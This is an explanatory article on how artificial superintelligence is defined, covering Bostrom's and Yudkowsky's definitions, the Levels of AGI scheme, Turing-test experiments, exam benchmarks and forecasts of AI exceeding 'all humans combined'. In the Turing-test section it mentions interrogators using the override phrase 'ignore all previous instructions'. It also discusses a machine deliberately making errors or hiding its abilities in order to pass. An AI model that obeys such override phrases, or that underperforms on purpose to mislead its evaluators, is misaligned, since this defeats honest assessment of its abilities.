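# Defining artificial superintelligence by its breadth across cognitive domains

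## What does "superintelligence" mean?

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is hypothetical AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive domains. A cognitive domain is a family of related mental abilities, such as perception, social understanding or mathematics. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a less demanding standard, referring to AI that roughly matches a human across most cognitive tasks. Both terms describe breadth of ability as well as level of performance, so a pocket calculator is neither, even though it outperforms every human at arithmetic.

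### From Good to Bostrom

Definitions of superintelligence have required breadth from the start. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". In a passage reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, he reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. That argument requires only a machine that surpasses people at designing machines, but Good's definition covers all intellectual activities. He thought the machines of his day were faster and more accurate than people at routine calculation but less imaginative.

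The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its modern name and a more explicit list of the fields it covers. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". His examples were social skills, wisdom and creativity in science. Bostrom left open what it runs on (such as a computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue) and whether it has conscious experiences.

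Bostrom then used breadth to rule out companies and the scientific community as superintelligences. Both can do things that no individual can, but he argued that they are not intellects and that in many fields they do much worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". This is a demanding reading of "practically every field", since science as a whole outdoes any individual at discovery, the activity that people most often hope a superintelligence will take over.

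By 2009 Bostrom was using "intelligence" for a whole "panoply of cognitive capacities", including creativity, social intuition and wisdom. His best-known definition of superintelligence, from the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, requires an intellect to greatly exceed human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Erler and Müller 2025, *AI as IA*). Bostrom offered this definition tentatively, and he had others. Wilks (2019), in a Gresham College lecture critical of Bostrom, quotes one that requires greatly outperforming "the best current human minds" in "many very general cognitive domains", which Bostrom conceded was vague. Wilks explains that the definition has to mention domains because computers have long beaten people in narrow ones, from arithmetic to chess.

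All of these wordings require breadth, but they differ in how much. An AI that was far better than everyone at science, engineering and strategy but hopeless at small talk would arguably meet the standard of "many very general" domains, though it might well fail "virtually all". Most later disputes over whether a system is or would be superintelligent are about how to interpret wording like this.

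According to Erler and Müller, Bostrom also spoke of "domain-specific" superintelligences, which vastly surpass people in one area and have no use outside it. Erler and Müller give the examples of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaZero, Google's program for Go, chess and shogi. Without the qualifier, "superintelligence" refers to the broad kind.

### Three choices in every definition

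Anyone defining superintelligence has to decide which domains count, which humans the machine must beat, and by how much. Those humans, called the human baseline, might be the median adult, the best expert in each field or an organised group.

Later writers have defined superintelligence in quite different ways. In a short, strict definition written for a wiki in 2016, *Superintelligent*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky requires that performance in every cognitive domain be either far above that of all humans or perfect. *Position*, by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), proposes a graded scheme called "Levels of AGI", with ASI at the top. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of the essay *Keep the Future Human*, compares the machine with human experts taken together.

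| Definition | Which domains | Which humans | What margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | all intellectual activities | any individual, however clever | far above |
| Bostrom, 1998 | practically every field | the best human brains | much smarter |
| Bostrom, 2014 | virtually all domains of interest | "humans", with no further detail | greatly above |
| Yudkowsky, 2016 | all cognitive domains | all humans | significant, or perfect performance |
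| Morris and colleagues, 2023 | most of a wide range of non-physical tasks | every human | none stated |
| Keep the Future Human | all domains | collective human expertise | far above |

The baseline of "the best human brains" could mean the single most gifted person alive, or the best person in each field, such as the best physicist for physics and the best negotiator for negotiation. The second standard is far higher, because nobody is the best at everything. Keep the Future Human makes this point about "full" AGI, defined as top expert performance at essentially all cognitive tasks, which it places just below superintelligence. It notes that no human has that kind of intelligence, and that only a large collection of top experts would have it between them.

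The phrase "human-level" has the same problem. The *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online seminar on Bostrom's book, pointed out that one has to ask which humans, how many, and at which tasks. It also observed that if the test were replacing people in their jobs, farm machinery might have passed it long ago, since almost everyone used to work in farming.

The definitions also disagree about margin, which the table doesn't show. A system slightly better than the top specialist in every field would outperform all humans, so Morris and colleagues would class it as ASI. Good and Bostrom would not, because "far" and "greatly" in their definitions require a wide margin. Depending on the domains chosen, a definition can also require abilities beyond those of any human. Morris and colleagues suggest that an ASI might have skills that humans lack, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals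 or communicating with animals.

These choices also explain why the labels AGI and ASI overlap. Shane Legg, who helped to popularise the term AGI, described it as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. OpenAI's charter requires it to outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes a sample definition that requires an AI to beat "the smartest humans" at all human cognitive skills, which is already ASI by the standard of Morris and colleagues. People can therefore disagree about whether a machine is an AGI or a superintelligence even when they agree about everything it can do.

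### Ability within a single domain

Before asking about breadth it helps to have a scale for one domain at a time. Yudkowsky's has five steps:

- **Subhuman:** worse than most humans.
- **Par-human:** about as good as most humans, better in some places and worse in others.
- **Weakly superhuman:** beats every human most of the time, and most humans every time.
- **Strongly superhuman:** beats all humans by a significant margin.
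- **Optimal:** nothing could do better.

The last step is included because some domains leave no room for a large lead. Anyone can learn to play perfect tic-tac-toe with a little practice, and even a superintelligence can only draw against perfect play. A definition that required a large lead in every domain would therefore disqualify every possible machine, so Yudkowsky accepts "optimal" as an alternative to "strongly superhuman". He adds that the real world offers more options than the moves on the board, so a superintelligence that badly wanted to win an actual game might sabotage its opponent.

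Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal* gives a longer version of this scale and illustrates it by comparing chess programs with human players over fifty years. In 1966 a chess program could do nothing that a master could not. By 1986 programs were still clearly weaker but occasionally found a surprising move, and in 1991 one on a home computer traded wins with a strong amateur. Programs matched exceptional players just before 1996, and by 2006 they always won. Around 2016 (the wiki gives this date tentatively) they reached a stage it calls "efficient", at which human advice no longer improves the machine's play.

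The most useful distinction in the longer scale is between superiority and efficiency. Even within one domain, a program can be strongly superhuman without being efficient. It may play well enough to shock the masters, yet still have strange weak spots and occasionally make a move that they can see is wrong.

Yudkowsky's full superintelligence has no such gaps. He expects its judgements to be efficient relative to every human and every human group. It may not know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun, but no person should be able to predict that its estimate will be 10% too low because hydrogen atoms are light, since the machine would already have allowed for that. This is a much stricter standard than a high average score, and almost no test could show that a real system meets it.

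### Faster, more numerous or deeper

Bostrom's 2014 book also distinguishes three ways a machine can exceed people. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much smarter, so it can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot.

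The reading group's digest of the chapter, *Superintelligence 5*, compares the forms of superintelligence to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. The forms suit different work, and collectives do best on tasks that split into parts. The Effective Altruism Forum page *are corporations superintelligent* illustrates the limits of collectives with existing companies, which can design every part of a smartphone at once but could never write an operating system in a minute, however many people they hired. Bostrom thought that any of the forms could eventually lead to the others, so in the long run all of them could perform the same tasks.

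Breadth is still required. A sped-up human mind is as broad as the original, and EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* gives Bostrom's definition of the collective form as requiring superior performance "across many very general domains". Today's companies don't meet that definition, and companies didn't meet his 1998 definition either.

### Depth and breadth together

Levels of AGI puts the two dimensions side by side. Performance is depth, meaning how a system compares with people on a given task. Generality is breadth, the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given level of performance. Above "No AI", the performance levels run as follows:

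| Level | Standard |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | equal to an unskilled human, or somewhat better |
| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile |
| 4. Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | at least the 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | outperforms 100% of humans |

Each of these levels applies to both narrow and general AI, but only a general system at level 5 is called ASI. AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins, is a narrow system at level 5.

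Google DeepMind's later paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), treats the scheme as a first step. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits Morris and colleagues with making generality an explicit axis when others had only assumed it, but finds that the link between percentiles and levels needs to be specified further. The generality axis also has only two settings, narrow and general, whereas *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) divides generality into levels.

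Stockfish, a chess engine, is superhuman in ability but extremely narrow in scope. It will beat the world champion at chess, but it cannot explain the rules of the game.

An ordinary adult, by contrast, can follow a film, notice that a friend is upset, plan a journey and learn a new card game in an evening, all moderately well. Yet she might not rate as "Competent" on Morris and colleagues' scale, because its percentiles refer to people who already have the skill in question. The scale compares her English with that of fluent speakers and her programming with that of programmers, even if she has never learned to program. If the list of skilled tasks is long enough, probably no one reaches the median on most of them.

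The arguments are about the third case, such as an AI that proves theorems better than nearly any mathematician and writes excellent software, yet loses track of who knows what in a conversation and cannot tell when it is guessing. An AI's capability profile is its level in each domain, reported separately. People call a profile jagged, or spiky, when it is far above human level in some domains and below it in others. Arbital advises against the term "human-equivalent" because it suggests a machine about as good as a person at both conversation and arithmetic, a balance that is unlikely ever to occur.

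Morris and colleagues expected such unevenness. In September 2023 they rated the leading chatbots "Competent" at short essays and simple coding but only "Emerging" at most other tasks, including mathematics. Those ratings are long out of date. They also wanted developers to publish a system's level on each kind of task, because the order in which it gains skills can matter for safety, and that reasoning still applies. They give the example of a machine that masters chemical engineering before ethical reasoning, which they consider a dangerous combination.

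"Levels of AGI" bases a system's overall rating on the level it reaches on most tasks, even if it performs much better on some. The paper doesn't specify what share of tasks counts as "most", but suggests that it would be very high and probably below 100%, because individual people are also uneven across tasks and still count as generally intelligent.

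## Why is matching humans on a test not enough?

Rating a system on many tasks takes a lot of work, so people have often looked for a single decisive test. The best known is the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as a person in a typed conversation. Language models can now pass it in its usual form, so there is some evidence about what passing shows.

### Turing's imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too meaningless to discuss, with one that an experiment could answer. He started from a parlour game for three people. A man and a woman sit in one room, and an interrogator in another knows them only as X and Y. The interrogator sends them questions and then has to say which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator,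 while the woman tries to help. They type their replies so that their voices don't identify them.

Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as in the game between a man and a woman. Most modern versions drop the question of sex, and the interrogator only has to tell the person from the machine.

Turing's criterion was a comparison with the original game. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that the 70% figure people sometimes treat as his pass mark was a prediction about machines around the year 2000. He expected that by then an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes.

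Turing gave a short sample of the questioning. The interrogator asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, and the witness declines, saying it never could write poetry. The interrogator then asks it to add 34957 and 70764. After about 30 seconds the witness answers 105621, but the correct sum is 105721.

Turing doesn't comment on the slip, but it is probably deliberate. Later in the paper he considers the objection that an interrogator could identify a machine by its "deadly accuracy" at arithmetic. He replies that a machine programmed for the game would make mistakes on purpose to confuse the interrogator. So even in Turing's original version of the test, a machine might have to perform below its ability to play well.

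### Language models pass

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, report the first experiment in which AI systems passed that test. They released the main results in 2025. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online workers, who each played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as human witness. The interrogator chatted with a person and an AI on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which was human. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained, with a median length of eight messages and 4.2 minutes.

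Jones and Bergen mainly tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, each with two prompts. In the minimal prompt, they told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and they supplied background such as recent news. In the "persona" prompt, they also asked it to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, they included an older model, GPT-4o, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules. If interrogators couldn't spot even ELIZA, the experiment would show only that they were guessing.

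| AI witness | Instructions | Time limit | How often interrogators picked it as the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | persona | 5 minutes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | persona | 5 minutes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | minimal | 5 minutes | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | minimal | 5 minutes | 36% |
| ELIZA | fixed rules | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-4o | minimal | 5 minutes | 21% |
| GPT-5 | persona | 15 minutes | 59% |
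| LLaMa-3.1-405B | persona | 15 minutes | 56% |
| ELIZA | fixed rules | 15 minutes | 17% |

A score of 50% means interrogators could not tell the machine from the person. GPT-4.5 with the persona did significantly better than that, so interrogators picked it as the human more often than they picked the actual person. Without the persona, they usually identified the person correctly. Jones and Bergen don't think needing a persona undermines the result, since every program needs some instructions, and a model without any would admit to being an AI. But it does show a limit. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that the models could appear humanlike but were less able to work out how to do so.

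Jones and Bergen ran the 15-minute games in the table as a replication with 205 online workers because five minutes might be too short. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had retired. The outcome changed little, even though each conversation had nearly three times as many messages.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a longer test in Finnish. They expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail because Finnish has relatively little training data and a large gap between its written and spoken forms. They described the experiment to the model and had it write its own instructions. In 36 games of 30 to 100 minutes, the judge was right in 17, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. The limit that Bergen noticed may therefore already be gone.

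This is weaker evidence than it looks, because 36 games are too few to rule out that judges are really right about two times in three. The judges asked about five questions each on average, so even the long games involved little questioning. The researchers also had the model match the length of the human's answer, which removed one possible clue.

Judges have done slightly better than chance in other formats. *Who are you?* describes a two-party version in which over 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a human or a bot. They were right in 68% of games overall and in 60% of games against bots. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants compared real group discussions with ones generated by GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B, and identified the human one 61% of the time. Longer discussions were not significantly easier to identify.

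### What a pass leaves out

For defining superintelligence, the most serious objection to Turing's imitation game is that the machine has to imitate a human. Turing raised this objection himself, noting that a man pretending to be a computer would do very badly because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away. Similarly, a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do. Turing called the objection "a very strong one", but answered that we needn't worry about it if a machine can play the game well anyway.

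That answer works for Turing's purpose, because he wanted a pass to be enough to settle the question about thinking and didn't need every thinking machine to pass. It doesn't work for superintelligence, because the abilities that would make a machine superintelligent are the ones it would have to hide to pass. The experiments support this. One of the most accurate reasons interrogators gave Jones and Bergen for judging a witness human was that it didn't know something. In the Finnish experiment, ChatGPT wrote itself instructions that included not trying to appear intelligent or helpful.

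Even a perfect imitator can only match humans on a Turing test. GPT-4.5 scored above parity, at 73%, but this only means that it fit the interrogators' idea of a person better than the human witnesses did. Jones and Bergen suggest that the witnesses might have done equally well if told to play a slangy, introverted 19-year-old. A machine of average human ability and one that could outthink every living scientist would get the same score if both were good mimics. Bostrom's and Good's definitions require a wide margin over humans, which the test can't measure.

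The test also runs through text alone. Turing intended this, because he wanted to separate intellectual abilities from physical ones. But seeing is partly an intellectual ability, and a typed chat hardly tests it. That is a large omission at the moment. When Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave current models tasks that people find simple, in *Humanity's First Exam*, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception.

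Researchers can extend Turing-like tests beyond chat by adding images. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) compared 37 AI systems with 636 people on three language tasks, including conversation and word association, and three visual tasks, such as estimating colours and predicting where people look. They ran 72,191 separate tests with human and AI judges. However, the goal in each task is still to be indistinguishable from a person.

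Finally, the result depends on the judge. LLaMa with its persona won 65% of its games against the online workers but only 45% against the undergraduates, who could ask each other about campus life. In Finland, judges treated colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human in 23 rounds and were right in only two. They were fluent in Finnish but had an outdated idea of what an AI could write. Segersven and Henttonen conclude that the test measures a relation between a machine and a particular group of people at a particular time, not a level of machine intelligence.

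Judges also don't ask very searching questions. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12%. The most accurate interrogators typed something bizarre or tried a "jailbreak", such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions, but neither strategy has much to do with intelligence. ELIZA's 23% is weaker evidence against the test than it seems, since many people judged it human because it was too rude or sarcastic to fit their picture of an AI.

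### Would a longer test with better judges help?

Defenders of the test can reply that these are faults of short, casual games. Turing thought that question and answer could introduce almost any field of human endeavour. He compared his game to an oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, the examiner asks why a sonnet says "a summer's day" rather than "a spring day". The candidate answers that "a spring day" wouldn't scan, and the examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would. An examiner can learn much more from a few exchanges like that than from small talk.

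The best-known attempt at a stricter version is a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who said that a computer would pass by 2029, and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, who said that it wouldn't. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, gives the rules. Three judges each interview one computer and three people by text message, for two hours apiece, so a single trial takes 24 hours of interviews. The computer then has to meet two conditions:

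- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
- When the judges rank the four candidates from least to most human, its median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

In *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002), Kapor argued that much of what people know about living in a body was never written down, so a machine that learned from books would lack it. A smart judge could expose the gap, he argued, because judges can ask about any subject, including personal history, art and social relationships, and about connections between them.

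The evidence so far is mixed on whether questions about human experience can expose a machine. Such questions were among the least effective strategies in Jones and Bergen's games, which they attribute to the large amount of writing in the training data about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. But Segersven and Henttonen mention a 2025 test among rock climbers in which the model could reproduce the slang and the facts but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Specialists who question a machine about their own lives may therefore be able to tell it from a human for longer than the general public can, though forecasters don't expect this to last long. Barnett (2020) posted Kurzweil's bet on the forecasting site Metaculus as *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, and the crowd has given Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning.

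A pass under these rules would be much better evidence than a pass in a five-minute test. Three judges with eight hours each could cover a good part of human thought, and they would probably find any serious weakness in the machine's conversation or reasoning. That largely answers the complaint about judges, if the organisers choose them well. The test would still be restricted to text, but image tasks could cover some of what it misses.

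A longer test would still reward imitation and measure only parity with humans. Under the rules, the computer should respond in as human a way as possible, so a machine that proved a new theorem halfway through an interview would lose. Kurzweil describes a pass as a demonstration of "human-level intelligence". Passing a long test with expert judges would be reasonable evidence of AGI, but it could not distinguish AGI from superintelligence.

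### IQ tests

IQ tests and exams avoid the problem of imitation because the machine is scored on correct answers, and it can outscore every person who has taken the same test. But its score can still be hard to interpret.

An IQ score ranks a person against other people. Test designers give the test to a large sample of people and set the scale so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15. A score of 145 means a person did better than all but about one in 740 people. The top scorer among the world's roughly eight billion people would have an IQ of about 195. Above that there is nobody left to be ranked against, so a claim that some future AI has an IQ of 1,000 has no definite meaning. Actual tests usually stop at around 160, because so few people in the sample score higher.

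An ordinary score is also difficult to interpret. An IQ test takes an hour or two and contains tasks that hardly matter in themselves, such as repeating a string of digits backwards. Psychologists use these tasks because people who do well on them also tend to do well at many other kinds of thinking, a pattern summarised by a statistical "general factor". Because of this correlation, a person who does well on the test can probably also follow an argument or plan a holiday, so nobody has to check those abilities separately.

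A machine's abilities may not correlate the way a person's do. A phone can reverse a million digits but can't plan anything, and a dictionary program would do very well on a vocabulary test. Language models are far more general than either, so their scores are more informative. But giving a chatbot an IQ of 130 based on puzzles alone assumes that its puzzle scores predict its other abilities, as a person's do, and someone still has to show that this is true for AI systems.

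### Humanity's Last Exam and the ceiling effect

Hard exams test more of what people care about. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) contains 2,500 questions from dozens of subjects, including mathematics, the humanities and the natural sciences. Its makers wrote it because models were already scoring over 90% on MMLU, a popular earlier exam, which left little room to measure progress. Specialists around the world supplied the questions, each with a single checkable answer that a quick internet search would not find.

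When Humanity's Last Exam came out in January 2025, the leading models got fewer than one question in ten right and were often confident in their wrong answers. The exam was hard for them partly because its makers had tested candidate questions on the leading models of the time, so it concentrated on what those models couldn't do (*Watson & Holmes*, 2026). By early 2026, the top score had reached about 38%, according to the same paper. Later that year, before new models came out in the autumn, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 55.5% (Artificial Analysis, *Humanity's Last Exam*).

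No individual could answer most of these questions, so a high score shows a breadth of academic knowledge that no person has. But some human expert already knew the answer to each one. A machine that scored 100% would have matched the question writers taken together, but a far better machine would get the same score, so the test could not distinguish between the two. This is known as a ceiling effect. An exam with an answer key also leaves out questions that nobody has answered yet, which is where a superintelligence would be most useful.

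Models were still short of the ceiling on Humanity's Last Exam at 55.5%, but they have quickly reached it on other tests. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5*, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on Tier 4 as recently as early 2026, and Fable 5 then reached 88%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4, 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench. A successor twice as capable could hardly improve on these scores. OpenAI also says the model helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, which is more informative about ability beyond the human level than another two points on Tier 4 would be.

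Another problem is contamination. If an exam's questions and answers get into a model's training data, the model can recall an answer that it could not have worked out. This is an obvious risk for Humanity's Last Exam, which is public. Outsiders can't inspect the training data, so they can't easily tell how much of the rise in scores since early 2025 comes from contamination. One precaution is to keep most of the questions secret, as Kelly and colleagues did when they released only about a fifth of theirs.

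Their exam is also a good test of whether high scores on hard questions predict high scores on easy ones. The researchers chose its 544 prompts, which come in families of four close variants, to be simple for people and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. In one, the model has to count how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them.

The top five models answered correctly 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to answer correctly across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, their average fell to 85.8%, and some weaker models did much worse. A mathematician wouldn't need this exam, because we can assume that someone who solves research problems can count mugs every time. We can't safely assume that about AI systems. A score on a hard exam is good evidence of how well a system answers hard exam questions, but its other abilities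 need their own tests.

### Moving the goalposts

AI researchers often complain that once a machine passes a test, sceptics decide that the test never measured intelligence. Turing described a similar objection, in which people grant that machines could do everything he had mentioned but insist that no machine will ever do some further thing. His examples included having a sense of humour, falling in love and enjoying strawberries and cream. He thought that people were generalising from the limited machines they had seen.

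Once most models score near the top of a test, there is good reason to replace it with a harder one that can distinguish between them. Humanity's Last Exam was meant to be the last closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* already lists it among "legacy" evaluations, and the firm's main index now uses a version called HLE-Diamond. Replacing a test for this reason doesn't have to mean changing the definition of intelligence.

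The complaint that skeptics keep changing the standard for intelligence is fairer when they change it only after a machine has succeeded. One way to check is to see when the objection first appeared. Kapor wrote in 2002 that he could imagine a machine getting a perfect score on the SAT, the American college admission test, or winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, because both rely on recalling facts. So he was not making excuses when machines later did well at such things. He also claimed that a computer could not fool a smart judge about human experience, and he will have been wrong if Kurzweil wins their bet.

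The main objections to treating a Turing test pass as a sign of superintelligence are fair because they were made long before GPT-4.5 existed. Turing described the problem of imitation in 1950, and Bostrom first defined superintelligence in 1998. Someone who accepts Bostrom's definition can decline to call GPT-4.5 superintelligent without changing the standard.

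## What would "smarter than all humans combined" mean?

A test that people can pass can't show how far above people a machine is. Comparing the machine with all of humanity seems to fix this by setting a much higher standard. The best-known forecasts of this kind come from Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI. In March 2024 he posted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year and "probably smarter than all humans combined" by 2029. According to Inquirer Tech's *Elon Musk* (2024), he was replying to a clip in which Ray Kurzweil repeated his prediction that AI would match any one person by 2029.

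He has repeated the forecast many times since, with different dates and wording:

| Date of forecast | Any single human | All humans | Musk's words for the second milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 2025 | 2029 | "smarter than all humans combined" |
| October 2024 | 2025 or 2026 | about three years later | "do what all humans can do combined" |
| September 2025 | 2026 | about 2030 | "smarter than the sum of all humans" |
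| January 2026 | 2026 or 2027 | 2030 or 2031 | "smarter than all of humanity collectively" |

Fortune (2024) reported the October version from an investment summit in Riyadh. The Singju Post transcribed the September 2025 version from the *All-In* podcast, and the World Economic Forum published a transcript of the January 2026 one, which Musk gave at its Davos meeting. In another interview that month he was "confident" of 2030, according to Fortune. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* reports that by July he thought AI might pass the sum of human intelligence within five years. So over 28 months his predicted date moved about two years later and remained about five years away.

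The wording changes matter more than the date changes. An AI that can "do what all humans can do combined" has to perform tasks, while an AI that exceeds a "sum" only has to score higher on some scale. None of the versions includes a method for combining the intelligence of eight billion people, and the threshold could be almost anywhere depending on the method.

### Adding people up

Adding up IQ scores can't measure humanity's combined intelligence, because IQ only ranks people and its average of 100 is a convention. With that average, eight billion people have a total IQ of 800 billion. If psychologists had set the average at zero, with negative scores for people below it, the total would be zero, and anyone slightly above average would score higher than all humans combined.

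Doubling an IQ has the same problem. On *All-In*, Musk suggested as a rough rule of thumb that ten times more computing power might double a system's intelligence, taking it from an IQ of 100 to 200. But the IQ scale has no true zero, so 200 is not twice as much intelligence as 100, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. If scores follow a normal curve all the way out, about one person in 76 billion would reach an IQ of 200. That figure measures how rare the score is, not how much more a machine at that level could do.

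Other quantities can be added together. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Musk wondered how many "petawatts of intelligence" would be silicon and how many biological. He guessed that AI would exceed the sum of human intelligence in five or six years, and that people would eventually account for less than 1% of the total.

If "all humans combined" is measured in watts, the total is not very hard to beat. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so eight billion brains use about 160 gigawatts. That is about a third of the 500 gigawatts that Musk gives as average US electricity use. In the same interview, he discussed launching at least 100 gigawatts of solar-powered computing into space every year, starting in three or four years. Two years of launches at that rate would give AI chips more power than all the brains on Earth. But this is a forecast about electricity, which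 doesn't measure how much useful thinking gets done. Chips and brains do different amounts of it per watt, and a data centre uses just as much power when its output is worthless.

Counting workers is more sensible. Suppose one running copy of an AI can do the work of one person. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that "effective compute" is growing about tenfold a year. This figure combines better chips, more spending on chips, and algorithms that need less computing for the same result. If the number of copies grew at the same rate, a million would become eight billion in just under four years.

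This would also explain the three-year gap in Musk's October 2024 forecast. Tenfold growth each year for three years is a factor of 1,000, so there would have to be about eight million copies when AI first matched a single person. Musk didn't give this calculation, and it's only a guess at his reasoning.

A count of workers measures how much work AI can do, but not whether it can do anything that people can't, or even everything that they can. If a model miscounts coffee mugs, eight billion copies of it will too. Copying a system increases its output in the domains where it is already good but doesn't add new domains, so AI could exceed humanity on this measure while the system itself fell well short of superintelligence.

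### The best of eight billion

A second reading is that the machine has to beat the best that humanity has to offer, meaning the cleverest person alive. On a normal curve that person is about 6.3 standard deviations above the mean, which is where the top IQ of about 195 comes from. Smaller groups give surprisingly similar answers:

| Group size | Level that one member exceeds | IQ |
|---|---|---|
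| 1,000 | 3.1 standard deviations above the mean | 146 |
| 1 million | 4.8 | 171 |
| 8 billion | 6.3 | 195 |

Going from a million people to eight billion makes the group 8,000 times larger but raises the top score by only 24 points. Doubling the world's population would add less than two more. The exact figures aren't reliable, because there are no test scores six standard deviations out to show whether the normal curve still holds there. But with any thin-tailed curve, extra people would hardly raise the maximum.

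Musk can't just mean "smarter than the cleverest person alive". An AI smarter than any single human would already have met that standard, so there would be no reason to wait another three to five years for the second milestone.

The stricter version of this baseline compares the machine with the best person in each field. Musk's September 2025 wording for his first milestone, "smarter than any single human at anything", comes close to this, as does the top level of Morris and colleagues' scheme. But the comparison is still with one person at a time. Even the best person in any field could not design an airliner alone, while large teams of less gifted people regularly do.

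### An organised group

"Combined" most naturally means that people work together. How much this helps depends on whether the work can be divided. A thousand people can proofread a thousand pages in the time one person takes to proofread one, but they can't start correcting a draft before someone has written it.

The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this argument in 1967 about computers with many processors. Let *s* be the share of a project that people must do in order, one step after another, and let *N* be the number of people who split the rest equally. The project then goes faster by a factor of

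1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*) / *N*).

A project might take one person 100 months, a tenth of which is work that must be done in sequence. Ten people would need 10 months for the sequential part and 9 months for the other 90 months of work. They would finish in 19 months, about 5.3 times faster than one person. A hundred people would need 10.9 months, and a thousand would need about 10.1. The entire population of the world would still need 10 months, so no number of people can make the project more than ten times faster.

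The formula overstates what large groups can do, because it assumes that coordination takes no time or effort. In an organisation of 30,000 people, about 450 million pairs might need to talk to each other. Genewein and colleagues point out that people communicate slowly, so large human organisations usually need deep hierarchies to pass information up and decisions down. Beyond some size, extra people probably make most projects slower. Eight billion people working on one proof would do worse than a few hundred well-chosen mathematicians.

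A machine that thinks faster has an advantage that a larger group can't match, because it also shortens the sequential steps. One worker at ten times human speed would finish the example project in 10 months, the shortest time humanity could ever achieve. Ten such workers would finish it in 1.9 months. The speedup applies only to steps that consist of thinking. Genewein and colleagues note that even researchers who run entirely on computers will have to wait for the results of experiments, particularly physical ones.

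Genewein and colleagues name parallel work and the diversity that comes from specialisation as the two main sources of collective intelligence in human organisations. Because of that diversity, a research institute can solve a problem that needs a chemist, a statistician and a surgeon even if no individual could learn enough to solve it. Genewein and colleagues write that it is an open question whether many copies of one language model get a similar benefit from starting with different instructions. If the copies don't, a group of them mostly gains speed as it grows, while a group of people also gains breadth.

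### Experiments on group intelligence

Psychologists have tried to measure the ability of groups directly. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, studied 699 people working in groups of two to five. The tasks included visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiating over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single statistical factor explained over 40% of the variation in scores. Individuals show a similar pattern on mental tests.

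Surprisingly, this group factor was only weakly related to the members' average or highest IQ. Groups did better if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes and shared the talking more evenly.

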